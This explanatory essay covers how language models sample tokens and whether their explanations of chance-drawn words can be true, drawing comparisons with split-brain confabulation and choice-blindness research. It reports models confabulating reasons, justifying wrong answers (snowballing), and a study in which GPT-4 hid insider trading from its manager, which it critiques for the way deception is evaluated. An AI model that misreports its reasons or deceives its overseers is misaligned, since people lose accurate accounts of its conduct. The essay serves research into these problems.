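# When a language model's word was drawn by chance: sampling randomness and explanations after the fact

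## How a model's next word is drawn, and why that makes explanation difficult

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a great deal of text, and it writes by adding one small piece of text at a time. At each step, the network scores every piece that could come next, and a separate procedure picks one, usually using a random number. A user who finds the result odd can ask the model why it wrote that word, and will usually get a reason. If the random number determined the choice, whether that reason can be true depends on what the network computed before the pick and what information about the pick remains afterwards.

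### From text to probabilities

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically 50,000 to 200,000 according to *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers in other fields. Every token in the vocabulary is a candidate each time the model generates the next one.

A step begins with the text so far, which includes the user's question, any instructions the user does not see, and whatever the model has already written. From this text the network computes its internal state, a large collection of numbers (activations) that it builds up layer by layer. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out what happens next. The activations at the last position of the text form a vector h. The network also holds a learned vector w_i for each token i in the vocabulary, and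 the better the two vectors line up, the higher the token's raw score, or logit:

z_i = w_i · h + b_i

where b_i is a learned constant for that token. Logits can be negative, and they have no fixed sum. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum over all candidates makes the values add up to one. T is the temperature. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) traces the name to an analogy with statistical mechanics and notes that the parameter is typically used when a model generates text, not when it trains. At T = 1, the network's probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the leading candidates, and higher temperatures spread it more evenly.

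Hydari and Iqbal illustrate this with an imaginary customer-support system that has only four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. They vary the temperature while keeping the logits fixed.

| Candidate | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
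| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

As T approaches zero, the top candidate's probability approaches one. The formula is undefined at zero, so software usually skips the draw at that setting and takes the highest-scoring token. This is called greedy decoding, and it tends to produce flat text that gets stuck repeating itself. Aboulalaâ (2026) also objects on statistical grounds in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that if a continuation is right in 45 percent of similar contexts, a model that writes it every time uses it too often.

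Temperature rescales the candidates' probabilities but never removes a candidate, and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens has a long tail of bad options. Aboulalaâ puts the tail's combined probability at a few percent. At 3 percent, a 500-token output is almost certain to contain at least one implausible token, and everything after that token has to continue from it. Developers therefore often cut off the tail before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, often between 0.9 and 0.95. Either way, the software discards the other tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. In the support example at T = 1, top-k with k = 2 leaves looking up the order at about 0.76 and escalating at about 0.24, while top-p with p = 0.9 removes only the denial. Top-k keeps the same number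 of candidates at every step, whereas top-p keeps very few when one token dominates and many when the probabilities are spread out.

These systems normally choose words by random draw. Aboulalaâ reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the temperature to 1.0 by default for developers, and that several frontier models now reject any other sampling settings. The companies do not disclose the settings they use in their own chat products.

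### The draw

Up to this point, the same network given the same text produces the same probabilities, provided the computing conditions are controlled. Chance enters with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting value (the seed) into a stream of numbers that appear random. The generator produces the same stream whenever it starts from the same seed.

For each token, the software takes the next number, u, between 0 and 1, from the stream. It adds up the candidates' probabilities in list order and stops at the first candidate where the running total exceeds u. In the support example at T = 1, the totals are 0.637, 0.839, 0.981 and 1. If u is 0.40, the system looks up the order. If u is 0.70, it escalates the case. Aboulalaâ compares the procedure to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces whose lengths match the tokens' probabilities, and writes that the dart carries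 "no information about language".

The order of the list is arbitrary too. Had the software listed the same four candidates from the bottom up, a draw of 0.70 would have led the system to look up the order instead. Reordering leaves each token's probability unchanged, but it changes which token a particular number picks. So if the system escalated a customer's case on a draw of 0.70, it did so partly because of how the list was sorted. Instead of using a running total, many implementations add an independent random amount, unrelated to the token's meaning, to each candidate's score (the logit divided by the temperature) and take the highest result. Aboulalaâ shows that this method, known as the Gumbel-max trick, gives exactly the same odds.

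The software then appends the chosen token to the text, and the cycle starts again. It appends only the token, without the number u or the other candidates and their probabilities. A token that had a 2 percent chance of being chosen therefore looks the same in the text as one that was almost certain.

### Why a token was likely, and why it won

Barolo gives an illustrative set of probabilities for the word after "The study found that". The model might put 8 percent on "participants", 6 on "women", 5 on "men" and 3 on "students", with the rest scattered over thousands of other tokens. If the draw produces "students", the network's calculation contains a reason why that word was a serious candidate, here called a computed reason. Something in the internal state raised the token's logit above those of thousands of others, perhaps because of an earlier mention of a university or just the frequency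 of such sentences in the training text.

The network's computation does not explain why the model wrote "students" and not "participants", because the network scored "participants" higher. With the candidates in the order given, the same internal state yields "students" for any u from 0.19 up to 0.22 and "participants" for any u below 0.08.

The reason a token scored high is often also the reason it appeared. After "The capital of France is", one token holds nearly all the probability, so whatever gave it that score almost fully explains why it appeared. The two explanations differ more when the probabilities are spread out. A top candidate at 45 percent is still passed over in 55 draws out of 100, and over ten such steps in a row, the top candidate would be chosen every time in only about one run in 2,900. The draw can also change more than the wording. It can send a customer's case down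 a different path, or open an answer with a wrong "No" that the network had ranked lower.

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the opening essay of his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Donald Davidson drew a distinction that fits this gap. A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. Davidson discusses a driver who approaches a turn, knows he ought to signal, knows that raising an arm is how one signals, and raises his arm. The driver had a reason to raise his arm, but that may not be why he raised it. If he also wanted to greet a friend on the pavement, two reasons would fit the movement equally well, and we couldn't tell from his wants and beliefs alone which one led him to raise his arm.

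On Davidson's view, the reason for which someone acted must also have caused the act. That reason is a pairing of an attitude (wanting to signal) with a belief (that raising the arm is signalling). Many philosophers of the time denied that reasons could be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus. He also had to accommodate the fact that people usually know their own reasons without looking for evidence. Speaks (2004) points out in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that Davidson accepts they are sometimes wrong about them, but does little to explain how anyone could know a causal fact this directly.

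The distinction also applies to tokens, whether or not a language model wants or believes things. If the model explains that it wrote "students" because undergraduates are the usual subjects of such research, the explanation fits the word and may even describe part of the computation that raised the token's probability to 3 percent. But it doesn't explain why "students" came out instead of "participants", because no such reason selected one over the other.

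### The claim in its strong form

Doubts about models' explanations of themselves are older and broader than this argument. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, observed that when a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and produces more text by the same process, without consulting a record of how the first output came about. Sarkar proposed the word "exoplanation" for the result, because it stands outside the process it seems to describe. A forum post, *AI chatbots don't know why they did it*, argued more bluntly that a chatbot retains the text it wrote but not how it chose that text, so its explanation can match the earlier process only by coincidence.

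A commenter on that post objected that the network is deterministic apart from the draws, so when it rereads the conversation it should rebuild the internal state behind its earlier words. The architecture supports this up to a point. Each position in the text takes in only what came before it, so a question added at the end does not change the earlier calculations, and software commonly stores part of their results for later steps to use. Another commenter doubted that the network could do much with these stored results, because the original token emerged only after the last layer, with no layers left to examine it. Whether models do read their own states is still disputed. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that it may be premature to conclude that they do, and that behaviour alone cannot establish it.

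For a token that won by chance, though, the objection is only partly right. A perfect reconstruction of the earlier state recovers the probabilities, 8 percent for "participants" and 3 percent for "students", but not the random number u. From the word on the page, one can infer only that u fell in the interval for "students", which is equivalent to saying that "students" was drawn.

The strong form of the claim is therefore that any explanation of why a chance draw picked one word over another must invent a cause. Such an explanation can't be right even occasionally, because the model's internal state holds no fact about why that word was picked. The claim applies to the more usual reply, which cites a preference or a purpose. A model would invent nothing if it said that several words were likely and the draw picked this one, or if it declined to answer.

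The psychological term for such a reply is confabulation, a sincere or fluent explanation that does not report what caused the act. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) stresses that patients who confabulate are not lying, because they believe what they say. Language models explain themselves fluently, whether or not they believe what they say. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers gave six frontier models a matching task, told them the correct answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 produced the most self-critical explanations and opened 108 of 114 by thanking the user. The study concludes that such explanations are better read as a genre of plausible text than as a readout of the process behind the judgment. This supports the general suspicion but does not test the strong claim, which would require knowing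 which tokens the draw had decided. There is also some evidence that models can sometimes tell where a word came from. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude models typically disowned a word that experimenters had placed in their turn.

The blog post *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (2023) compared language models with split-brain patients, whose main connection between the two halves of the brain has been cut by surgeons. The speaking half of such a patient's brain will readily explain an act that the other half began, such as pointing to a picture of a shovel. The patient's act has a real cause in the silent half, but no part of the network contains the missing reason for a token that was selected by chance.

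## The split-brain patient who explained the shovel

In a callosotomy, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the left and right halves of the brain. They do it as a last resort, when drugs have failed, to keep epileptic seizures from spreading from one half to the other. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016), in *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism*, note that the patients hold sensible conversations, move in a coordinated way and often keep a job, and that they report feeling no different. The loss shows up only when a researcher gets information into one hemisphere without the other.

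The layout of the nervous system makes this possible. What a person sees to the left of the point they are looking at goes first to the right hemisphere, and what they see to the right goes first to the left hemisphere. This is true of each eye separately, so covering one eye does not isolate a hemisphere. Each hemisphere also has most of the control over the opposite hand. In most people, speech depends on the left hemisphere alone. This division has little effect while the callosum is intact, because a picture that reaches one hemisphere soon reaches the other.

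*A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes how Michael Gazzaniga, then a graduate student, used this layout in the 1960s. He had patients keep their eyes still and flashed pictures to one side of a screen for about a quarter of a second, so that eye movements wouldn't spoil the test. The patients could name pictures shown on the right but not those shown on the left, yet their left hand could pick out the object that matched a picture on the left.

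### The claw and the snow

The patient in the best-known test is known as P.S. He was a right-handed boy who had severe convulsions at about age two that began on the left side of his brain. His seizures returned at ten and resisted treatment, and surgeons cut his callosum completely in January 1976. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, found that his right hemisphere could read but not produce speech. When they put a question to that hemisphere alone, P.S. could spell out an answer in Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand. He spelled "automobile race" as the job he would choose, but said aloud that he would be a draftsman.

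Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described the test in their book *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They flashed two pictures at once. A chicken claw on the right of the screen reached P.S.'s left hemisphere, and a snow scene on the left reached his right hemisphere. He then had to point to cards with pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken, which matched the claw, and his left hand pointed to a shovel, which matched the snow.

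The experimenters then asked P.S. why he had chosen those cards. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (Marinsek, Turner and colleagues, 2014) quotes him as saying that it was simple. The claw went with the chicken, he said, "and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

Half of this answer is correct. The picture of the claw had reached the speaking side of his brain, which is why his right hand chose the chicken. But chickens had nothing to do with why his left hand chose the shovel. P.S. could see that hand pointing at the shovel, and he had a claw in mind, so he supplied a link between them. He gave both explanations with the same ease, and a listener who had not seen the screen could not have told which was true.

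Simple commands produced the same kind of answer. LeDoux and colleagues report that P.S. stood after the words "stand up" went to his right hemisphere. When an experimenter asked aloud why he had stood, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." A psychology textbook from Macmillan Learning gives the example of a patient who obeys the command "Walk" and explains that he is going into the house for a Coke. Marinsek and Gazzaniga describe a patient who stood up on command and said he was thirsty and wanted a drink.

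These anecdotes are good evidence that patients give such explanations, but we can't tell much from them about how often, because the reports seldom include counts. LeDoux and his co-authors write that P.S. gave such explanations routinely, but they don't report how many times he was asked or how often he said he didn't know.

Gazzaniga called the process behind these answers the interpreter and located it in the left hemisphere. He and his colleagues first explained it with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that a mismatch between what people expect and what happens causes stress that they try to reduce. On this account, P.S. finds himself standing without having decided to stand, and coming up with a reason removes the discomfort.

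Marinsek and colleagues propose that the left hemisphere specialises in forming hypotheses and the right in rejecting those that conflict with the evidence. If so, the speaking side of P.S.'s brain lacked both the snow scene and its usual check on a bad guess. Part of their evidence comes from people with damage to the right hemisphere, who can keep believing things that are plainly false. One patient believed that her left arm belonged to her mother. After researchers ran cold water into her left ear, which temporarily raised activity in her right hemisphere, she recognised the arm as her own for up to two hours.

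The interpreter does not lead patients to claim every movement as their own, though. One of the first patients to have the operation found herself opening a door with her right hand while pushing it shut with her left. She blamed the muscles of her left side for not coordinating with the rest. Marinsek and Gazzaniga take this to mean that patients stop claiming control when their hands are in open conflict, although they still feel like one person. P.S. faced no such conflict when he pointed at the shovel, which was a sensible card to choose, and he had an explanation ready.

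### How anyone knows he was wrong

The experimenters knew that P.S. was wrong because they had supplied the cause of his choice, the snow scene, and knew which hemisphere had seen it. They could also have replaced the scene with another picture to see whether his left hand chose another card.

The snow scene that caused the choice also makes sense of it, because people use shovels to clear snow. This comes close to what Davidson required of a reason, that it both make sense of the act and cause it. Cleaning out the shed makes sense of the choice just as well, but it did not cause it.

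P.S. still had the true explanation, too, in his right hemisphere, which could not speak. It could have directed his left hand to a picture of snow, and since he could spell with Scrabble letters, he might even have put the explanation into words.

A model that wrote "students" where "participants" was more likely may arrive at its explanation in much the same way P.S. did, from a visible result and some general knowledge that makes the result look sensible. But P.S. can be corrected by telling him about the snow, whereas an engineer who had logged the model's random number could prove that it determined the word and still have no better reason to offer.

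### Looking for patterns in chance

One split-brain experiment did involve real randomness. In *The left hemisphere's role in hypothesis formation* (2000), George Wolford, Michael Miller and Gazzaniga had two patients repeatedly guess which of two events would come next. One event was more common, but the order was random. The researchers tested each hemisphere separately.

Suppose a shape appears at the top of a screen on 70 percent of trials and at the bottom on 30 percent. The best strategy is to guess "top" every time, which is right 70 percent of the time. A player who guesses "top" on a random 70 percent of trials and "bottom" on the rest is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Most people still spread their guesses in roughly the proportions they have seen, which psychologists call frequency matching or probability matching. Other animals tend to settle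 on the more common option, which is called maximising.

In both patients, the left hemisphere came close to matching and the right came close to maximising. Patients with damage to only one side of the brain showed a similar difference. Wolford and his colleagues explained matching as a search for a pattern, since a player who thinks the sequence has an order will keep trying to predict the rarer event. On this reading, the left hemisphere, which explained the shovel, also looks for order in a random sequence.

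This is the closest the split-brain research comes to the case of a randomly sampled token, but it is still not a close match. The patients were predicting events on a screen, and nobody asked them to explain an action of their own that had been determined by chance.

Later work also weakened the claim about the left hemisphere. Miller, Valsangkar-Smyth and colleagues (2005), in *Brain activations associated with probability matching*, scanned the brains of 22 healthy volunteers while they played the game with the 70 to 30 split. Eighteen of them matched, guessing "top" on between 56 and 82 percent of trials. The other four soon settled on "top", and one said he had realised this would get him the most correct answers. Participants commonly said afterwards that they had been searching for a pattern. But while the matchers were guessing, the extra brain activity was mostly in the right hemisphere.

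That activity disappeared when the researchers compared guessing with a task in which people had to remember where a shape had appeared three trials earlier. It therefore probably came from keeping track of recent trials, so it doesn't show where the search for patterns takes place. The original account is harder to reconcile with *Probability matching in the right hemisphere* (Miller and Valsangkar-Smyth, 2005), in which a split-brain patient guessed which of two types of face would appear. This time the right hemisphere matched and the left did not. Miller and colleagues concluded that the interpreter might operate in both hemispheres, depending on the material.

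Psychologists also disagree about why people match. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* discusses evidence for the pattern-search account, namely that people who match when there is no pattern do better than others when there is one. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* attributes matching mainly to people trying out the other option and giving too much weight to recent outcomes, neither of which would require a theory about the sequence. The volunteers' own statements favour the search for patterns, but the split-brain cases give reason to doubt statements of that kind.

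### How divided the patients are

This evidence comes from very few people. About a dozen split-brain patients have been studied repeatedly, according to Discover's *the last of the split brain patients*, and they are growing old. They also differed in their surgery. Surgeons cut every major connection between the hemispheres in some patients and only the corpus callosum in others, as *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) points out. P.S. was unusual even in this group. LeDoux and colleagues warned in 1977 that his right hemisphere showed what can exist in a brain, not necessarily what normally exists.

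The hemispheres may also exchange information without the callosum. Deeper connections survive the operation, and patients have years to learn to cue themselves. A small eye or face movement made by one hemisphere can signal to the other where something appeared, or which of a few familiar items it was. Researchers trained one patient, Joe, to cue himself openly. They flashed a digit to his right hemisphere, he guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he reached the right number.

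Yair Pinto and colleagues raised a more basic challenge in 2017. According to de Haan and colleagues, Pinto's group found that a patient could report when and where something appeared anywhere in his visual field, whether he answered aloud or with either hand. He was better at matching pictures when they appeared on the left and better at matching pictures to words when they appeared on the right, however he responded. The classic account predicts that his left hand would do better with pictures on the left and his speech with pictures on the right. His perception seemed to be divided even though his control of his body seemed largely unified.

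One interpretation is that such a patient has a single consciousness that receives two unconnected streams of information, and another is that there are two conscious agents who have learned to coordinate. De Haan and his co-authors, who include Pinto and several researchers who disagree with him, concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to decide between these views.

The dispute only slightly weakens the shovel story. Leaks and cues could explain how a patient correctly names a picture shown on the left, but P.S. gave a wrong explanation for his choice. If information about the snow scene had reached the hemisphere that produced his speech, he would presumably have mentioned it. Whether he had one consciousness or two, the snow scene guided his choice, and he then explained that choice by something else. Pinto's findings do make it risky to assume that the left hand's responses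 reflect only the right hemisphere.

More recent work on partly cut callosa shows that a small amount of remaining tissue can keep the hemispheres communicating. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, every patient with a complete cut showed signs of disconnection. A patient known as BT*, whose surgeons had spared only the splenium, the rear end of the callosum, showed none in any of the areas tested. Conclusions about divided brains therefore depend on the cut being complete. P.S. could not name the words that LeDoux and colleagues flashed to his right hemisphere, even as he spelled out answers to them, which is direct evidence that word meanings did not pass between his hemispheres.

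Patients can also feel confident in a judgment when they lack the information to make it. In *Visual integration across fixation*, patient DDC was very poor at judging whether two shapes on opposite sides of the screen matched, but felt sure that he was doing well. When a slower task made him compare the shapes one after the other, he could combine the information.

### People with intact brains

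Ordinary people may be a better comparison for a language model, since they have no disconnected hemisphere that holds the real reason. For *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but from left to right they attracted 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent of the choices. People explained their choice by the qualities of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When asked whether position could have played a part, nearly everyone denied it.

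The stocking choice resembles the token case in a way that the shovel choice does not. A stocking's position on the right has no bearing on its quality, just as a token's place in the software's list has no bearing on its meaning. The pairs were also identical, so quality could not explain why a shopper chose one over another. But position had a regular effect, which a researcher could find by testing enough shoppers, whereas a series of independent draws has no pattern beyond the probabilities themselves.

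Ben Newell and David Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), questioned whether the shoppers were wrong about why they chose as they did. The shoppers may have looked from left to right and preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the last. If so, their judgment of quality was the immediate cause of their choice, and position mattered only because it set the order in which they looked. They were then right to say that they chose on quality, although any who said the chosen pair was better made were still mistaken.

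In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied more broadly that people can report fairly well what they are attending to during a task, but do badly when asked afterwards about causes they never had in mind. If so, the stocking experiment is a poor guide to self-explanation in general. But their argument gives little reason to trust a model's explanation of a random draw, however soon someone asks for it.

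In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at once on about 13 percent of these trials. Including those who said later that they had suspected something raised the figure to about a quarter at most.

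Many participants then explained a choice they had not made. Some praised a smile or a pair of earrings that only the face they had rejected had, so their explanation could not have described the original decision. Johansson and Hall called the effect choice blindness, and researchers have since tried similar switches on language models.

An explanation that mentions earrings is as plainly false as P.S.'s explanation about the chicken shed. But other answers were vague enough to fit both faces, and some of those may have been true of the original choice. The participant had just chosen the other face because they preferred it, presumably for how it looked, so a vague answer could still describe a real preference.

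Claire Petitmengin and colleagues showed in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013) that careful questioning can bring out memories of a choice that ordinary questioning misses. They repeated the face experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants describe in detail how they had decided. For those choices, participants detected the switch 80 percent of the time. Careful questioning might likewise bring out more of what a network computed about a word, but not the random number used to pick it.

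The human case that most plausibly involves chance is the timing of voluntary movements. In the 1980s Benjamin Libet asked volunteers to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it. The readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain, began about half a second before the movement and roughly a third of a second before the volunteers said they had felt the urge to move. Many took this to mean that the brain decides to move before the person is aware of the decision.

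Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered another explanation in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (2012). In their model, a quantity x stands for the level of activity that leads to movement, and in each short interval Δt it changes by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is a weak, steady push that comes from the person having agreed to move at some point, kx is a leak that pulls the activity back down, and ξ is random noise, scaled by c. The push alone brings x close to a threshold without crossing it. The person moves when the noise happens to carry x over the threshold.

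The slow build-up is then partly a product of how researchers analyse the recordings. They align recordings of many movements at the moment each movement began, then average the activity leading up to it. Because each movement began when activity crossed the threshold, the noise just before it tends to be rising, and the average looks like gradual preparation. Schurger and his colleagues tested this by asking people who were waiting to move to respond immediately to clicks played at unpredictable times. In the fastest responses, brain activity had already drifted in the direction of movement before the click, as the model predicts if noise sometimes leaves a person close to the threshold.

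If this is right, someone asked "Why did you move just then?" is in much the same position as a model asked about a randomly sampled token. They moved because they had agreed to, but noise determined when. Answering "it felt like the right time" might describe the urge accurately without explaining why it came then and not two seconds later. But the noise in Schurger's model is brain activity that contributes to the level of activity that triggers the movement, whereas a language model's random number comes from outside the network.

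The evidence for the noise account is mixed. In *Do readiness potentials happen all the time?* (2020), Eoin Travers and colleagues, including Schurger, tested whether similar build-ups also appear when no movement follows, as would be expected if they came from a purely random process. They found many, but these were no more common before voluntary movements than in periods when participants were not allowed to move. Those with the right shape over time also tended to have the wrong distribution across the scalp. The researchers concluded that these build-ups were false positives and that the readiness potential may be a specific precursor of voluntary action.

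Noise may also matter less when people care about the result. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), Uri Maoz and colleagues had participants choose between charities. In some trials the choice affected which charity might receive $1,000, and in others both charities would benefit equally whatever the participant chose. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices and was largely absent before those that mattered. Sampling software draws a language model's tokens the same way whether the choice is between two synonyms or between "Yes" and "No" at the start of an answer.

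## A wrong "No" that the model itself ranked lower

Suppose a user asks a model a yes/no question whose correct answer is "Yes". The network gives "Yes" a logit of 2.0 and "No" a logit of 0.6, and all other tokens score too low to matter. At sampling temperature T, the probability of "Yes" depends only on the gap between the two logits and equals 1/(1 + exp(−1.4/T)).

| Temperature | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" | Answer when u = 0.85 |
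|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | No |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | No |

The last column assumes that the software lists "Yes" first, so it writes "Yes" whenever the random number u is below the probability of "Yes". If u is 0.85, the user gets the false answer "No" at T = 1 and the true answer "Yes" at T = 0.5, although the network computed the same logits both times.

A top-p cut can rule out the false answer. At T = 1 the probability of "Yes" is 0.802 before rounding, so with p = 0.8 the software keeps only "Yes". If the logit for "Yes" had been slightly lower, at 1.98, its probability would have been 0.799. The software would then have kept "No" as well, and about one run in five would have ended in the false answer.

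If the draw produces "No" and the user asks why, an explanation that presents "No" as the model's conclusion misrepresents the network's ranking, because the network gave "Yes" a much higher probability.

*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) reports a game of Twenty Questions in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Yes" when a player asked whether the hidden thing was relatively small. The player then had the model answer the same question repeatedly, with the earlier conversation unchanged, and got "Yes" 14 times and "No" twice. Neither answer was clearly wrong, because nothing had fixed what the hidden thing was. An experimenter needs questions with known answers to catch a model giving a false answer that the model itself ranked lower.

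### The equipment log

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) ran such an experiment on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download them and read their logits. His software wrote a twenty-line equipment log into the conversation, with entries such as a valve going offline or a motor fault. It then asked questions about the log, such as whether it contained more than five warnings when it contained seven.

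He chose counting questions because a model gives the wrong answer almost no probability on a simple lookup question. He varied the difficulty by changing the gap between the true count and the number in the question, from one to four. The true answer was "Yes" for some questions and "No" for others, so a model that just leaned towards "Yes" would not look accurate. He also worded each question in three ways.

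Shkolnikov recorded the logits of the two answers before the software sampled an answer from the same state. He calls the answer with the higher logit the model's "preference", a word that in this experiment refers only to the order of the logits.

Under the deployment sampling settings, the cut removed any chance of a false answer in most states, but the false answer remained possible in 123 of 480 states for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those states, about one sampled answer in five was false. If that rate held for both models, a user asking about all 480 states would have received a false answer about 5 percent of the time from Gemma and a little over 1 percent of the time from Qwen.

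Some of those false answers may have been ordinary mistakes rather than accidents of sampling. Shkolnikov reports that the true answer ranked higher in most of the states he tested, and that false answers came out even when it did. But the one-in-five figure covers every state where the false answer could be drawn, which may include some where the network ranked it first.

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) partly explains why sampling could so rarely have produced the false answer. Gemma 4 31B, a close relative of the Gemma model in the log experiment, put 99.5 percent of its probability on its top choice for the first token of a reply, and Qwen 3.6 27B put 97.4 percent. These replies were longer than a yes or no, so the figures don't carry over directly, but they suggest that chance often has very little effect on the first token in models of this kind.

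In a second version of the log experiment, Shkolnikov had an outside random selector choose the answer instead of the model. The selector had no access to the truth and returned one of two fixed strings, "Yes" or "No". It returned the false one about 53 percent of the time, roughly what a coin toss would give. The comparison is useful because a reader who saw only the transcript would find a question, a log that settles it and a false answer, and couldn't tell that the model hadn't chosen that answer.

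### Selection misattribution

Such a reader might make a mistake that Shkolnikov calls selection misattribution. It means taking an output as evidence that the model preferred it, when the network scored the truthful answer higher and the false one came out only because of how the software selected the token.

He illustrates the danger with a machine that tosses two coins. The first decides whether it says it will or will not trade on inside information, and the second decides whether it says it will or will not admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the machine says that it will trade and will not admit it. An observer who judged by the output alone would call that deceit, even though chance produced the output and there was no motive to keep the user ignorant.

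He applies the same criticism to a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader, acted on an inside tip and hid this from its manager. They sampled at temperature 0.9 with top-p at 0.95 and judged the model by what it wrote, without comparing the scores of the honest and dishonest replies. The criticism is strongest when the evidence is a single transcript or the behaviour is rare. If a model gives the same false answer in nine samples out of ten, chance is unlikely to explain it, because repeated samples reveal the probabilities.

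The order of the logits can also mislead, because several tokens may begin the same answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave 24 percent probability to "Saint", 12 percent to "St" and 13 percent to "C", all of which can begin an accepted name for the cathedral. It gave 31 percent to "Mos", which begins a wrong answer. Greedy decoding picks "Mos", so it produces a wrong answer without any randomness, even though the right answer had more total probability. A random draw would have started the right answer about half the time.

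Yeom and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models and found that, in 16 to 47 percent of wrong answers, the model had given the right answer a probability of at least 20 percent. These answers, too, came from greedy decoding. In about four-fifths of these cases, the top token fit the right answer but the model made a mistake later, for instance by continuing "Adam" with "Levine" instead of "Smith". To attribute a wrong answer to the random draw, one therefore has to know that a higher-scoring token was passed over, not only that the right answer was among the candidates.

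### After the "No"

Once the software has appended "No", the model computes every later token from text that already gives "No" as the answer. Hydari and Iqbal point out that in an agent, a system in which the model operates other software, a different token can also lead to a different tool call, and the tool's result becomes part of the next input.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) is the best-known study of what models do after an early wrong answer. Zhang, Press and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions, about whether a number was prime, whether a US senator fitted a description, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 percent of the time. When the answer was wrong, they went on to justify it. GPT-4 said that 10,733 was not prime because it was 3 × 3,577, but that product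 is 10,731.

The researchers then asked each model about its own false claims in a new conversation. GPT-4 rejected 87 percent of them, and ChatGPT 67 percent. For example, when asked separately whether 10,733 was divisible by 3, GPT-4 answered no. Zhang and colleagues called the pattern snowballing. They concluded that the false claims came from a tendency to stay consistent with the opening word, since the models could identify the claims as false when asked separately.

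The main experiments used greedy decoding, so the wrong opening word had scored highest and was not an unlucky draw. That word was "No" for the prime numbers and "Yes" for the senators and flights. The researchers had deliberately picked questions too hard for the network to work out in one step. Rates of error and snowballing stayed about as high at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. For a given question, though, a "No" drawn by chance leaves exactly the same text as a "No" that scored highest, so the model continues from both in the same way. We can't learn from this study how readily a model retracts a wrong answer when it favoured the right one. GPT-4 did admit its mistake and revise the answer in a limited number of cases.

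A newer experiment casts doubt on the idea that the model had the correct answer all along. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 answers in which a first wrong fact had led to further claims, replaced that fact and let the model continue. Putting in the correct fact cut the share of answers with a later error from 92.5 to 48.1 percent, but putting in a different wrong fact cut it by about as much. When asked for the fact on its own, the models got it right for only 2 of the 111 items.

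The first wrong fact clearly affected what came after it, but the models were not withholding a correct answer they could have given. In the other study, the flight list was in the prompt and the division was easy to check, whereas Sadi and colleagues asked about obscure facts. In the Yes/No example, the network gives the correct answer a higher probability when the word is drawn, so the example is closer to the cases in which a model could reject its own defence if asked separately.

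*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied the same process in long factual answers. In Qwen3 models, an unsupported claim made the next claim more likely to be unsupported, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. The comparison used only answers with both kinds of claim, to keep hard topics from producing the effect, though hard facts could still cluster within one answer. The model's entropy rose where the first unsupported claim began and fell by half within one token, so its uncertainty was much easier to detect when the word was drawn than a word later.

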